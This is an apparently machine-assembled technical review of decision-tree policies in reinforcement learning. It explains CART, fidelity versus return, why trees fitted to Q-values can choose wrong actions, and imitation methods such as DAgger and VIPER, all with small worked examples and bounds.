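# Decision-tree policies in reinforcement learning: faithfulness, performance and verification

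## Policies, value functions and decision trees

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn it more numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state it can be in. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network with thousands to millions of parameters, and a person cannot predict the agent's actions by reading them. A policy can also be a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state in which every branch ends in an action.

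Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, name three uses for decision-tree policies: formally verifying safety, predicting the agent's behaviour, and inspecting by hand which features matter to its decisions. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, add detecting misalignment, where an agent has learned to pursue something other than what its designers wanted. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted policies that could be verified for uses such as self-driving cars, robots and air traffic control. Existing solvers can verify a tree far more easily than a neural network because a tree divides the possible states into finitely many regions, each with simple borders and one known action.

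### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for each action a in each state s, a transition function giving the probabilities of the next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A state is usually a list of features, such as the position and speed of a cart. Tree policies need such a list because they choose actions by testing features.

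A policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state s. Following it produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, at most 1 and usually a little below it, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise J(π), the expected return over the starting states, and a policy that attains the maximum is optimal.

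Two functions break this total down by state. The state value V is the expected return from state s onwards under π. The action value Q, which is what "value function" will mean from here on, is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. Writing s′ for the next state:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$$

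The greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q value in each state. If the Q values are those of an optimal policy, the greedy policy is also optimal, so many algorithms, such as Q-learning, learn Q and derive the policy from it. The action gap of a state is the difference in Q between its best and second-best actions.

### A world of four cells

Kohler and colleagues use an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent stands in one of four cells, two by two, and can move right, left, up or down. The features are the coordinates of the cell's centre: x is 0.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right, y is 0.5 at the bottom and 1.5 at the top. The goal is the lower right cell, where the agent stays once it arrives. Actions earn nothing anywhere else. Set the reward for each action in the goal at 1 and γ at 0.99, and suppose that a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The goal is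 then worth 100, each of its neighbours 0.99 × 100 = 99, and the upper left cell 0.99 × 99 = 98.01. The optimal Q values follow:

| Cell | Right | Left | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (0.5, 1.5) | 98.01 | 97.03 | 97.03 | 98.01 |
| Upper right (1.5, 1.5) | 98.01 | 97.03 | 98.01 | 99.00 |
| Lower left (0.5, 0.5) | 99.00 | 98.01 | 97.03 | 98.01 |
| Goal (1.5, 0.5) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

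The agent must move down from the upper right and right from the lower left. In the upper left, it can move either down or right, and in the goal all four moves are equally good, so this world has eight optimal policies.

The action gap in the upper right cell is only 0.99, about one percent of the value at stake. It measures the loss from a single wrong move, because Q assumes that the agent follows the optimal policy afterwards. A policy that goes right in that cell pushes against the wall on every visit, never reaches the goal, and loses all 99.

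### Tree policies and how CART grows them

In a tree policy, each inner node compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf specifies an action. The policy chooses an action by starting at the root and following the branch that matches each comparison until it reaches a leaf. The depth of the tree is the largest number of comparisons on any path from the root to a leaf, so a tree of depth D has at most 2^D leaves. Because each comparison uses a single feature, every border between regions is parallel to an axis of the state space, and such trees are called axis-aligned. For the four cells, one comparison is enough: the agent goes right if x is at most 1 and down otherwise. An agent starting in the upper left goes right, then down, and reaches the goal. This tree is optimal from every cell, as is the tree that goes right if y is at most 1 and down otherwise.

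Axis-aligned trees approximate a slanted or curved border with a staircase, and a close approximation takes many nodes. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses oblique trees, whose nodes test a weighted sum of features. These trees need fewer splits, but their tests are harder to put into words.

Most methods for fitting trees to data rely on CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm from 1984. Its input is a set of examples, each a list of features with a label. The procedure, as scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a common Python implementation, describes it, starts with all n examples at the root. For every feature j and threshold t it divides them into a set L with feature j at most t and a set R with the rest, and scores the split by

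$$G = \frac{n_L}{n} H(L) + \frac{n_R}{n} H(R)$$

where H measures how mixed a set is. For labels that are categories, such as actions, a common choice of H is the Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, with p the share of the set that carries each label. It is zero when all the labels agree. For labels that are numbers, H is usually the mean squared distance from the set's average. CART keeps the split with the lowest G and then treats each half in the same way, until a set is pure, too small, or at the maximum depth. A leaf predicts the most common label in its set, or the average if the labels are numbers.

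Of the four cells, the two on the left are labelled "right" and the two on the right are labelled "down". The Gini impurity G at the root is 0.5. Splitting on y leaves one "right" and one "down" on each side, so G stays at 0.5. Splitting on x gives two pure halves and reduces G to 0, so CART chooses this split and finds the optimal tree.

CART does not always find the best tree, because it is greedy. It takes the best split now, without looking ahead, and never revises it. This sense of "greedy" is unrelated to greedy policies. Suppose the correct label were "right" in two diagonally opposite cells and "down" in the other two. A tree of depth 2 separates them perfectly, but no first split lowers the impurity, so CART has no basis for choosing one. Finding the best tree is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, so practical tools use the greedy method.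 The results can also be unstable. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a small change in the data may produce a completely different tree.

### What makes a tree readable

Only small trees deserve the reputation decision trees have for being easy to understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of "interpretable" that people confuse, two of which matter most for trees.

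A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and, given an input, work through every step to the output in reasonable time. For a tree, this depends on both the number of nodes and the depth. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, far too many to hold in mind, though each decision takes only ten comparisons. A reader therefore needs only a short path to check one action, but a small tree to understand what the agent does in general. Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree may well be less transparent than a compact neural network.

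Decomposability instead requires each part of the model (each input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a node described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Size matters only indirectly, because a larger tree has more parts to explain. Even a very small tree can fail this condition if its inputs have no clear meaning. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fit trees to agents that play Atari games, and the features in those trees are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A threshold on one of these numbers is easy to evaluate but means very little to a reader. Experiments are needed to determine how well people can read and use trees of various sizes.

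### Three trees that are easy to confuse

Quite different procedures can produce trees that look the same, and much of the disagreement in this field depends on which procedure is being discussed.

One procedure uses CART to fit a tree to a value function, with Q values as the labels and squared error as the impurity. Each leaf holds the average Q value of each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest average. For the table above, a single split on x or on y gives the same error, and either split produces an optimal policy. But CART minimises the error in the Q values without considering which action has the highest value.

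Another procedure copies a trained policy, called the teacher, by using CART to solve an ordinary classification problem in which the labels are the teacher's actions. Fitting a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one is called distillation. The standard example is VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced.

A tree can also be chosen by the return it earns, without a teacher. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) look for the best tree within a size limit using mixed-integer linear programming, a general technique for optimisation with yes-or-no choices. In simple environments such as blackjack, their trees of depth 3 came close to the optimal return. The method requires a complete specification of the MDP, whereas VIPER can learn from a simulator. In the four-cell example, such a search would produce one of the two optimal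 trees of depth 1 rather than the tree with no questions that always goes right, which earns nothing from either upper cell.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

People who call a tree faithful to its teacher may mean that it takes the same actions or that it earns the same return. Fidelity, the usual measure of agreement in actions, is the share of states in which the tree and the teacher take the same action. A fidelity figure means little unless the report specifies which states were used to compute it. Qian and colleagues report fidelity and return separately, as do Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, who measure fidelity by the distance between the tree's actions and the teacher's because the actions are continuous.

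Fidelity and performance can differ even with only four cells. A teacher that goes right in both left cells, down in the upper right and left in the goal is optimal, since every action is equally good in the goal. But it uses three actions, and a tree of depth 1 has only two leaves. CART again splits on x. The right-hand leaf now contains one "down" and one "left", and scikit-learn breaks the tie in favour of the action with the lower number in the list. If that is "down", the tree is optimal. If it is "left", an agent that starts in either upper cell moves back and forth between the two and never reaches the goal. Both trees agree with the teacher in three of the four cells, so both have a fidelity of 75 percent.

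This can also happen with learned policies. Kohler and colleagues trained agents on this grid with Q-learning and found that, when the algorithm broke ties by action number, the most likely result was a policy that goes left in the goal. Imitating that policy produced optimal trees less often than imitating one that broke ties at random, although the two policies were equally good.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a more extreme case that does not depend on a tie in a leaf. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and has T steps. A turning one step short of the left end leads down to a reward of T, and the right end has a reward of T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The optimal policy goes left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left agrees with the optimal policy at every step but one, yet it misses the turning and receives nothing, while a policy that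 always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and receives nearly the maximum reward. The turning is a critical state, one in which a wrong action loses much of the remaining return, but plain fidelity gives it the same weight as any other state.

There is a connection between the two meanings, but it is loose. A tree that takes the teacher's action in every state the teacher visits earns the teacher's return, since the two behave identically. Short of that, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves that the loss in return is at most

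$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value and ε is the rate of disagreement over the states the teacher visits, with earlier visits weighing more. At γ = 0.99 this comes to 20,000 × R_max × ε. No two policies can differ by more than 200 × R_max in any case, so the bound is informative only when disagreement is below one percent. A much tighter figure comes from weighting each disagreement by what it costs. On a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, that refinement improved on the general bound by a median factor of about 13,700.

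Reproducing the teacher's exact actions also makes the tree larger. In *dtControl2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) consider a robot on a hillside grid that must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and that slides south one time in ten whatever action it takes. A tree that reproduces an optimal controller in every state needs 33 nodes. Leaving out choices that don't affect the outcome, such as those in cells the robot never enters under that controller, reduces the tree to 21 nodes and keeps the probability of success optimal. If that probability may fall short of the optimum by 0.001, five nodes are enough for a tree that sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far side, then down.

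## Why a tree that fits the value function can choose the wrong actions

Five nodes are enough for the hillside robot's tree because it records only which way to move. A tree fitted to a value function must predict the value of every action in every state. CART grows such a tree by reducing the squared error of those predictions, so it splits where the values change most, which may not be where the best action changes.

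### Good values, wrong actions

A made-up example shows the effect in its simplest form. The state is a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent can go left or right. The values are

$$Q(x,\text{left}) = 10x - \tfrac{a}{2}, \qquad Q(x,\text{right}) = 10x + \tfrac{a}{2}$$

where a is 1 for x below 0.9 and −1 above it. Right is the better action in the first nine tenths of the range and left in the last tenth, and the action gap is 1 everywhere. A tree that asks only whether x is at most 0.9 is optimal.

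CART starts elsewhere. Before any split, the mean squared error over the two Q values is 8.42. A split at 0.9 would lower it by 2.34, but a split at 0.5 lowers it by 6.26, so CART splits almost exactly in the middle. For the same reason the next two splits fall near 0.25 and 0.75. With the borders at exact quarters, the four leaves hold these averages:

| Leaf | Left | Right | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
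| x up to 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | Right |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3.25 | 4.25 | Right |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 5.75 | 6.75 | Right |
| 0.75 to 1 | 8.65 | 8.85 | Right |

This tree explains 93 percent of the variance in the Q values, but its policy is to go right everywhere, as a tree with no splits would. The optimal tree, which splits once at 0.9, explains only 28 percent of the variance.

The reason is that a Q value mixes two kinds of information. One is how good the state is, which here is 10x, the average over the two actions. The other is the difference between the actions. If a tree's prediction is off by m in the average and by d in the difference, the squared errors of the two Q values add up to

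$$2m^2 + \frac{d^2}{2}$$

Only the difference, d, can change the policy. In the example, d accounts for 1 percent of the variance and the average for the other 99 percent, so a tree that fits only the average could score 99 percent without any information about which action to take.

Adding leaves eventually solves the problem. When CART splits the leaf between 0.75 and 1, the value varies so little within it that the best split is at 0.9, and the resulting five-leaf tree is optimal. A steeper slope requires more leaves. With 100x in place of 10x, even an eight-leaf tree changes its action too early, at about 0.875. CART would find 0.9 with its first split if the labels were the differences between the actions' Q values instead of the Q values themselves.

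Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, measured this competition for splits in a simple driving task. A vehicle accelerates left or right on a straight road with a wall at each end, and its reward depends on its speed and on which wall it hits. For each of four reward settings, they computed an optimal policy, recorded 10,000 steps of it, and grew trees of up to 200 leaves. They chose the splits in some trees to predict the action, in others to predict the value of the state, in others to predict how the state changes, and in the rest to predict all three. The trees split for the action alone always predicted the action best. Bewley and Lawry concluded that the value varies widely in some regions where the action stays the same, so predicting the value and predicting the action favor dividing different leaves. This conflict was strongest when hitting either wall carried a penalty of 100.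 The test is harsher than fitting Q values, because their value trees predict only one number per state, while a fit to Q values gives at least a little weight to the difference between actions.

A similar problem arises when a tree is fitted to the Q values of a trained neural network. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, fitted several kinds of tree to such networks on two standard control tasks and the game Flappy Bird. They found that a close fit to the Q values did not imply a similar return. On two of the three tasks, an older method fitted the values better than theirs, but their own trees came closest to the network's return. Each leaf of their trees holds a linear formula instead of a constant. In the example above, a tree with linear leaves would need only a single split, at 0.9, to reproduce every Q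 value exactly, because the formulas would account for the slope and only the change of action would require a split. The drawback is that a reader has to interpret a weighted sum in each leaf.

### How much a value error can cost

Accurate enough values do guarantee a good policy. Suppose that an estimate Q̂ is within ε of the optimal value Q* for every action in every state. Let a be the optimal action in state s, and b the action with the highest estimate. Then

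$$Q^*(s,a) - \epsilon \;\le\; \hat Q(s,a) \;\le\; \hat Q(s,b) \;\le\; Q^*(s,b) + \epsilon$$

so b is worse than a by at most 2ε. Wherever the action gap is larger than 2ε, the greedy action must therefore be the right one. Where the gap is smaller, the agent may choose wrongly, lose up to 2ε, and face the same risk in the next state. Write L(s) for the total loss, the optimal value of s minus its value under the greedy policy. It consists of the loss from this move and the discounted loss from the next state onwards:

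$$L(s) \le 2\epsilon + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s')]$$

Now take the state with the largest loss. The loss in the next state cannot be larger than that, so the largest loss is at most 2ε plus γ times itself, which gives

$$L_{\max} \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, published this argument, slightly tightening a 1987 bound by Bertsekas. They presented it as reassurance that small errors in the values cannot produce arbitrarily bad behaviour, but the bound is weak when γ is close to 1. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100 anyway. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require estimates within 0.005 of the true values in every state.

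The bound cannot be improved in general, as the upper right cell of the four-cell world shows. The action gap there is 0.99, so the two actions tie if the estimate for "down" is 0.495 too low and the estimate for "right" is 0.495 too high. Each error is half a percent of the return of 99. If the tie goes to "right", the agent loses all 99, which is exactly the bound, 2 × 0.495 / 0.01.

Singh and Yee note that computing ε requires the optimal values, which the estimate was supposed to replace. For a function that estimates the value of each state, they instead use δ, the largest change in any state's value when every value is recomputed once from the rewards and the estimated values of the next states. Then ε is at most δ/(1−γ), and the bound becomes 2δ/(1−γ)², which is 20,000δ at γ = 0.99.

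### Why a small average error is not enough

The guarantee depends on the largest error in any state, whereas CART minimises the average squared error. The four-leaf tree above has a root mean squared error of 0.76, but its largest error is 1.85, at x = 1, where it estimates the value of going left as 8.65 instead of 10.5. The guarantee therefore covers only states with an action gap above 3.7, and the example has none. Even an error of 50 adds only 0.005 to the average absolute error if it occurs in a state that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data.

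In practice, policies are often much better than the worst case allows. Farahmand explains why in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*. Once the error in a state falls below half the action gap, the greedy action is correct, and more accuracy doesn't change it. If the gap is tiny, a wrong choice loses little value. The harmful errors occur in states between these two cases, and a problem may have few such states. One of his examples is a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. After k rounds of computation, the error in the values shrank like γᵏ, while the loss of the greedy policy shrank like γ to the power 1.85k. At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error by a factor of 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115.

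Farahmand turns this into a theorem for problems with two actions. He assumes that small gaps are rare: the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, where a larger ζ means fewer small gaps. The expected loss is then at most

$$2^{1+\zeta}\, c\, C\, \epsilon^{1+\zeta}$$

Halving the error cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter when ζ = 1, but only to a half when ζ = 0, where the assumption imposes no constraint.

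He also proves a version with an average error in place of ε, which is the version that matters for a fitted tree. The average weights each state by how often the optimal policy visits it in the long run. This bound depends heavily on the factor C, which compares how often other policies visit each state with those weights. If some policy can reach a state that the optimal policy never visits in the long run, C is infinite and the bound is useless. This happens even with four cells. An optimal agent reaches the goal within two steps and stays there, so the other three cells have zero weight in the average, although they are the only cells where the choice of action matters.

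### States missing from the training data

A wrong action reduces the return by more than its own action gap when it takes the agent to states that the tree's training data doesn't cover. CART divides the whole state space, including the parts without data. In cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it, a good teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so its runs contain hardly any states with a steep tilt. The tree still has a leaf for those states, but the values in it are averages from upright ones. If the tree lets the pole lean a little too far, it then uses these averages to choose the next action, which is therefore more likely to be wrong as well.

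Such errors add up quickly. Suppose a tree picks the wrong action in 1 of every 100 steps, measured on the teacher's states. In a 200-step episode, the chance of at least one error is 87 percent. Bastani and colleagues give cart-pole as a case where a single failure loses all the remaining reward. If every error had that effect, the expected loss over T steps could reach about εT²/2, where ε is now the rate of wrong actions. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the tree can err, and the other from the reward each error can lose. The squared (1 − γ) in Garrido-Merchán's bound on the loss from disagreement has the same origin. A test set held out from the teacher's data does not reveal the problem, because the states missing from the training data are missing from the test set too.

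Adding data from more varied states helps with this, but a small tree then has to divide its leaves between covering the state space and being accurate where accuracy improves the return. Liu and colleagues compared the full record of the network's training, including its clumsy early attempts, with fresh data from the finished network, collected with random actions that became rarer over time. They warn that the training record contains many visits to poor states, which makes it harder for a tree to reach an optimal return.

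In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy studied value estimates that are constant on each region of a partition, as they are in the leaves of a tree. His bounds on the loss favour weighting each state by how often the resulting policy visits it. But fitting a tree this way requires visit frequencies that are unknown until the tree exists. One solution is to run the tree, label the states it reaches, and fit it again. Another is to give more weight to states where an error does more harm. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) starts from an already solved policy for deciding when a busy language-model service should lower the quality of its answers. It can therefore weight states by how often that policy visits them, and it judges the tree by how much value the tree loses.

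### Merging states before and after learning

A decision tree treats all states in a leaf the same way. This grouping is a form of state abstraction. Whether it is safe depends on what the grouped states have in common and on when the values are computed.

In the four-cell world, the split on x merges the two left cells and the two right ones. Averaging the final Q values does no harm there, because in the right-hand leaf "down" averages 99.50 and "right" averages 99.005.

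Now suppose that the agent has to learn the values while seeing only which leaf it is in. The right-hand leaf contains the goal, where every action earns 1, and the cell above it, where every action earns 0. If both cells count equally, any action in the leaf earns 0.5 on average. Moving down keeps the agent in the leaf, and so does moving right, whether into the wall or within the goal. Both actions are therefore worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. These values don't reflect the benefit of moving from the upper cell to the goal, because that move starts and ends in the same leaf. Weighting the cells differently changes the 50 but leaves the tie. The learner may therefore settle on moving right, which never reaches the goal from the upper cell.

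*Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation* shows more generally that, under suitable conditions, Q-learning on merged states converges to the solution of an averaged problem, in which each group of states has the average rewards and transitions of its members. The policy that solves this averaged problem may not solve the original one.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, set out which groupings are safe, restating theorems from a 2006 paper of theirs. Three of their cases matter for trees:

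| Merged states share | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal Q value of every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the greedy policy is optimal |
| Only the best action | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The split on x belongs in the bottom row because the two cells in each leaf have the same best action but different values. Most small trees probably belong there too, because groups can be large when their members need to share only the best action.

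Walsh and colleagues illustrate the choice of what to preserve when grouping states with a grid world whose states have a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. One useless action changes the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. Preserving all the Q values means keeping the colour, only to predict the penalty for an action the agent should never take. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y. Preserving the best action alone requires only X, but an agent that plans with X alone ends up with a suboptimal policy. They add that methods that search for a policy directly may still succeed with such groups, because the groups can still represent the optimal policy and only the values computed from them are misleading.

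In problems with continuous features, two states rarely have exactly the same Q values. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) show that merging states with similar Q values causes only a bounded loss. This makes value-preserving groups usable in practice, though they must be small where the values change quickly.

### The number of leaves that accurate values need

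Even when fitting the values accurately gives the right actions, it can take far more leaves than representing the policy directly. In the example with x, the guarantee requires every estimate to be within 0.5 of the true value, which is half the action gap. Each leaf can then span at most a tenth of the range, so the tree needs about ten leaves, while the policy needs two. If the value rose at the same rate along two features instead of one, the tree would need at least 400 leaves, and with four features, as in cart-pole, it would need more than 2.5 million. The policy would still need only one split if the best action depended on just one of the features. These leaf counts are what the guarantee requires, and a tree can choose the right actions with far fewer leaves, as the five-leaf tree did.

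In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) argue that earlier reinforcement-learning methods produced large trees because they split leaves to fit the Q values. U-Tree, a method from the 1990s, splits a leaf when doing so represents the Q values more accurately, even if the action stays the same. Conservative Q-Improvement splits a leaf only when the expected increase in the policy's reward is large enough. On a robot navigation task, its trees had about a tenth as many nodes as those of an earlier method and earned more reward. Some tasks need only a very small tree: on a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move to the right, Bastani and colleagues obtained the maximum reward with one comparison and two leaves.

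Theory supports the idea that values can be harder to represent than policies, though only for some problems. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs decision problems in which a moderately sized neural network with a fixed number of layers can represent the optimal policy but not the optimal values. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an environment where both are hard to represent. Each action moves the state by a rule with at most three straight-line pieces, but the optimal policy has exponentially many pieces and its value function is a fractal, so no small tree would do well there, whether it was fitted to the policy or the values.

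A teacher's Q values can also be easier to model than its actions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) considers a teacher whose actions depend on random noise that affects neither the rewards nor the next state. Copying this teacher requires modelling how it responds to the noise, but its Q values don't depend on the noise. The paper also shows that when the teacher is optimal, a set of candidate policies can be rewritten as an equally small set of stand-in value functions. Each function gives the maximum value to the actions its policy would take and zero to the rest. Such a function predicts returns badly but ranks the right action highest, and a tree could store it with no more leaves than the policy needs.

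Fitting a tree to Q values is therefore reasonable when the action gaps are large compared with the errors, the tree can have many leaves, and the data cover the states that the tree itself will reach. In Bewley and Lawry's results, trees that divided their splits equally between actions, values and changes of state fell furthest behind the action-only trees at around 50 to 100 leaves, and had almost caught up by 200. A program can easily check a tree of 200 leaves, so someone who only wants to verify a policy may be able to use the extra splits. Someone who wants to read the policy usually needs a smaller tree, where splits used to fit the values are most likely to leave the actions wrong.

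## Imitating a trained policy and correcting the tree in rounds

A tree trained on action labels does not use splits to represent values, and a trained network can supply a label for any state. Imitation therefore first trains a neural network by whatever method works best, then fits a tree to the network's actions.

The argument for imitating a trained policy is that it separates finding good behaviour from writing it down compactly. Bastani and colleagues draw on an argument from earlier work on model compression that large networks beat simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a tree may be able to represent a good policy that no tree-growing algorithm would have found on its own. Once the network is trained, fitting the tree is an ordinary classification problem, for which fast and well-tested tools are available. The network can label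 huge numbers of states with little computation, including states it would never reach itself, and the method needs only a simulator, not a full model of the environment. The teacher does not have to be a network. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) copied a human expert's rule for fertilising maize into a small tree that gave the same action as the rule every time.

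### Labelling the states the tree reaches

The simplest form of imitation is to run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to the record. As with fitted values, the weakness is that the record contains few of the states the tree reaches after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that more demonstrations do little to help. In one experiment, a person steered a racing kart around a track floating in space, and a linear controller learned to copy the steering from the screen image. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the person's laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the copy often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped from a distance and never demonstrated what to do right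 next to one.

Their solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to trees, it works as follows:

1. Run the teacher, record each state with the teacher's action, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of these states with the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add the labelled states to the data and fit a new tree to everything collected so far.
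5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

In step 2 the tree's own actions determine which states the run visits, and the teacher only labels those states afterwards. If the tree lets the pole in cart-pole lean too far, the next round's data will include steep tilts along with the teacher's corrections. On the kart track, with one lap per round, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. A variant lets the teacher take some of the actions in early rounds, when the learner may spend most of its time in useless states. In Super Mario Bros., halving the teacher's share of the actions each round slightly increased the average distance per stage, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long.

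DAgger also has a better guarantee than plain copying. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, a run lasts T steps without discounting, and the copy disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits. Plain copying can then lose up to T²ε. For DAgger, the bound is

$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{tree}) \;\le\; u\,T\,\epsilon + \text{a constant}$$

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy in hindsight, measured over the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately. With T = 200 and an error rate of 1 percent, the bound for plain copying is 400, which is more than the 200 points there are to lose. If the teacher can recover from any mistake after losing at most 3 points, u is 3 and DAgger's bound is 6 plus the constant. If one mistake can lose everything, u is 200 and DAgger's bound is 400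 plus the constant.

### Charging each mistake what it costs

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes how this can go wrong for a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy, so a controller that drives off the cliff at once can agree with the teacher at almost every step. The paper's method, AggreVaTe, interrupts a run at a random moment, tries an action, lets the teacher finish the run, and records the total cost. The learner then minimises these costs instead of the number of disagreements.

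Such trial runs are unnecessary if the teacher comes with a Q function, because Q already estimates what each action leads to. Bastani and colleagues use this in Q-DAgger. They define the loss in a state as V(s) − Q(s,π(s)), where V and Q are the teacher's values and π(s) is the tree's action. It is zero if the tree's action is as good as the teacher's. They prove that these losses, summed over the states the tree visits, equal the return the tree loses:

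$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big] = J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{tree})$$

This follows because Q(s,π(s)) is the reward for this step plus the expected V of the next state. Each term in the sum is therefore V now, minus the reward, minus V one step later. When the terms are added, every V cancels except the first, leaving the teacher's return from the start minus the rewards the tree collects.

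The sum is correct even though Q is calculated as if the teacher takes over after each move, which never happens, because the sum includes the loss from a mistake every time the copy repeats it. In the four-cell world, each push against the wall loses 0.99, and with discounting these losses add up to 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, the whole return. Garrido-Merchán computes the tighter figure from the same identity with the teacher and copy swapped, using the copy's values over the states the teacher visits.

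Minimising this loss directly is hard, so Q-DAgger replaces it with a simpler upper bound. Each disagreement counts in proportion to the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the loss from the worst possible action in that state. VIPER adapts the method to CART. It collects and labels states as DAgger does, but before fitting each tree it draws a new sample from the data, in which a state appears with probability proportional to its weight.

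VIPER therefore uses Q only to weight the states. The labels are still the teacher's actions, and the tree never predicts a value. In the earlier example with Q = 10x ± 0.5, the slope cancels in the subtraction, so every state has weight 1 and CART finds the border at 0.9 with its first split. In the four-cell world, the goal has weight zero, so the teacher's arbitrary move there can no longer determine a leaf's action.

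Some teachers have no Q function, including networks trained with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of each action's probability. The weight then measures how much more likely the network is to choose its most probable action than its least probable one, which may not match how much reward a mistake would lose.

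The guarantee for Q-DAgger is

$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{tree}) \;\le\; T\,\epsilon + \text{a small term}$$

where ε is now the weighted loss of the best policy in hindsight. The factor u has moved into ε, since a mistake in a critical state raises the weighted loss a great deal. The advantage is that a policy whose mistakes are all in harmless states has a small ε, whereas DAgger's bound multiplies every mistake by the worst case. The theorem also requires an enormous number of rounds, proportional to the square of T times the largest possible loss. With both at 200, that is 1.6 billion rounds before constants. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds for the game Pong.

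### The corridor, step by step

In Bastani and colleagues' corridor, the loss V(s) − Q(s,π(s)) shows where each policy goes wrong. Give the corridor nine cells on each side of the start, 30 steps, and α = 0.5. The turning, eight cells to the left, leads to a reward of 30, and the right end gives 29.5. A policy that only goes left and one that only goes right both leave the corridor after ten steps:

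| Policy | Steps that agree with the teacher | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 30 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 0.5 |

Going left loses no points until the turning, where the policy loses all 30 in one move. Going right is the wrong action in nine cells, but only the move into the right end loses any points. After any of the other eight moves, the teacher could take over in the next cell and still walk back to the turning in time.

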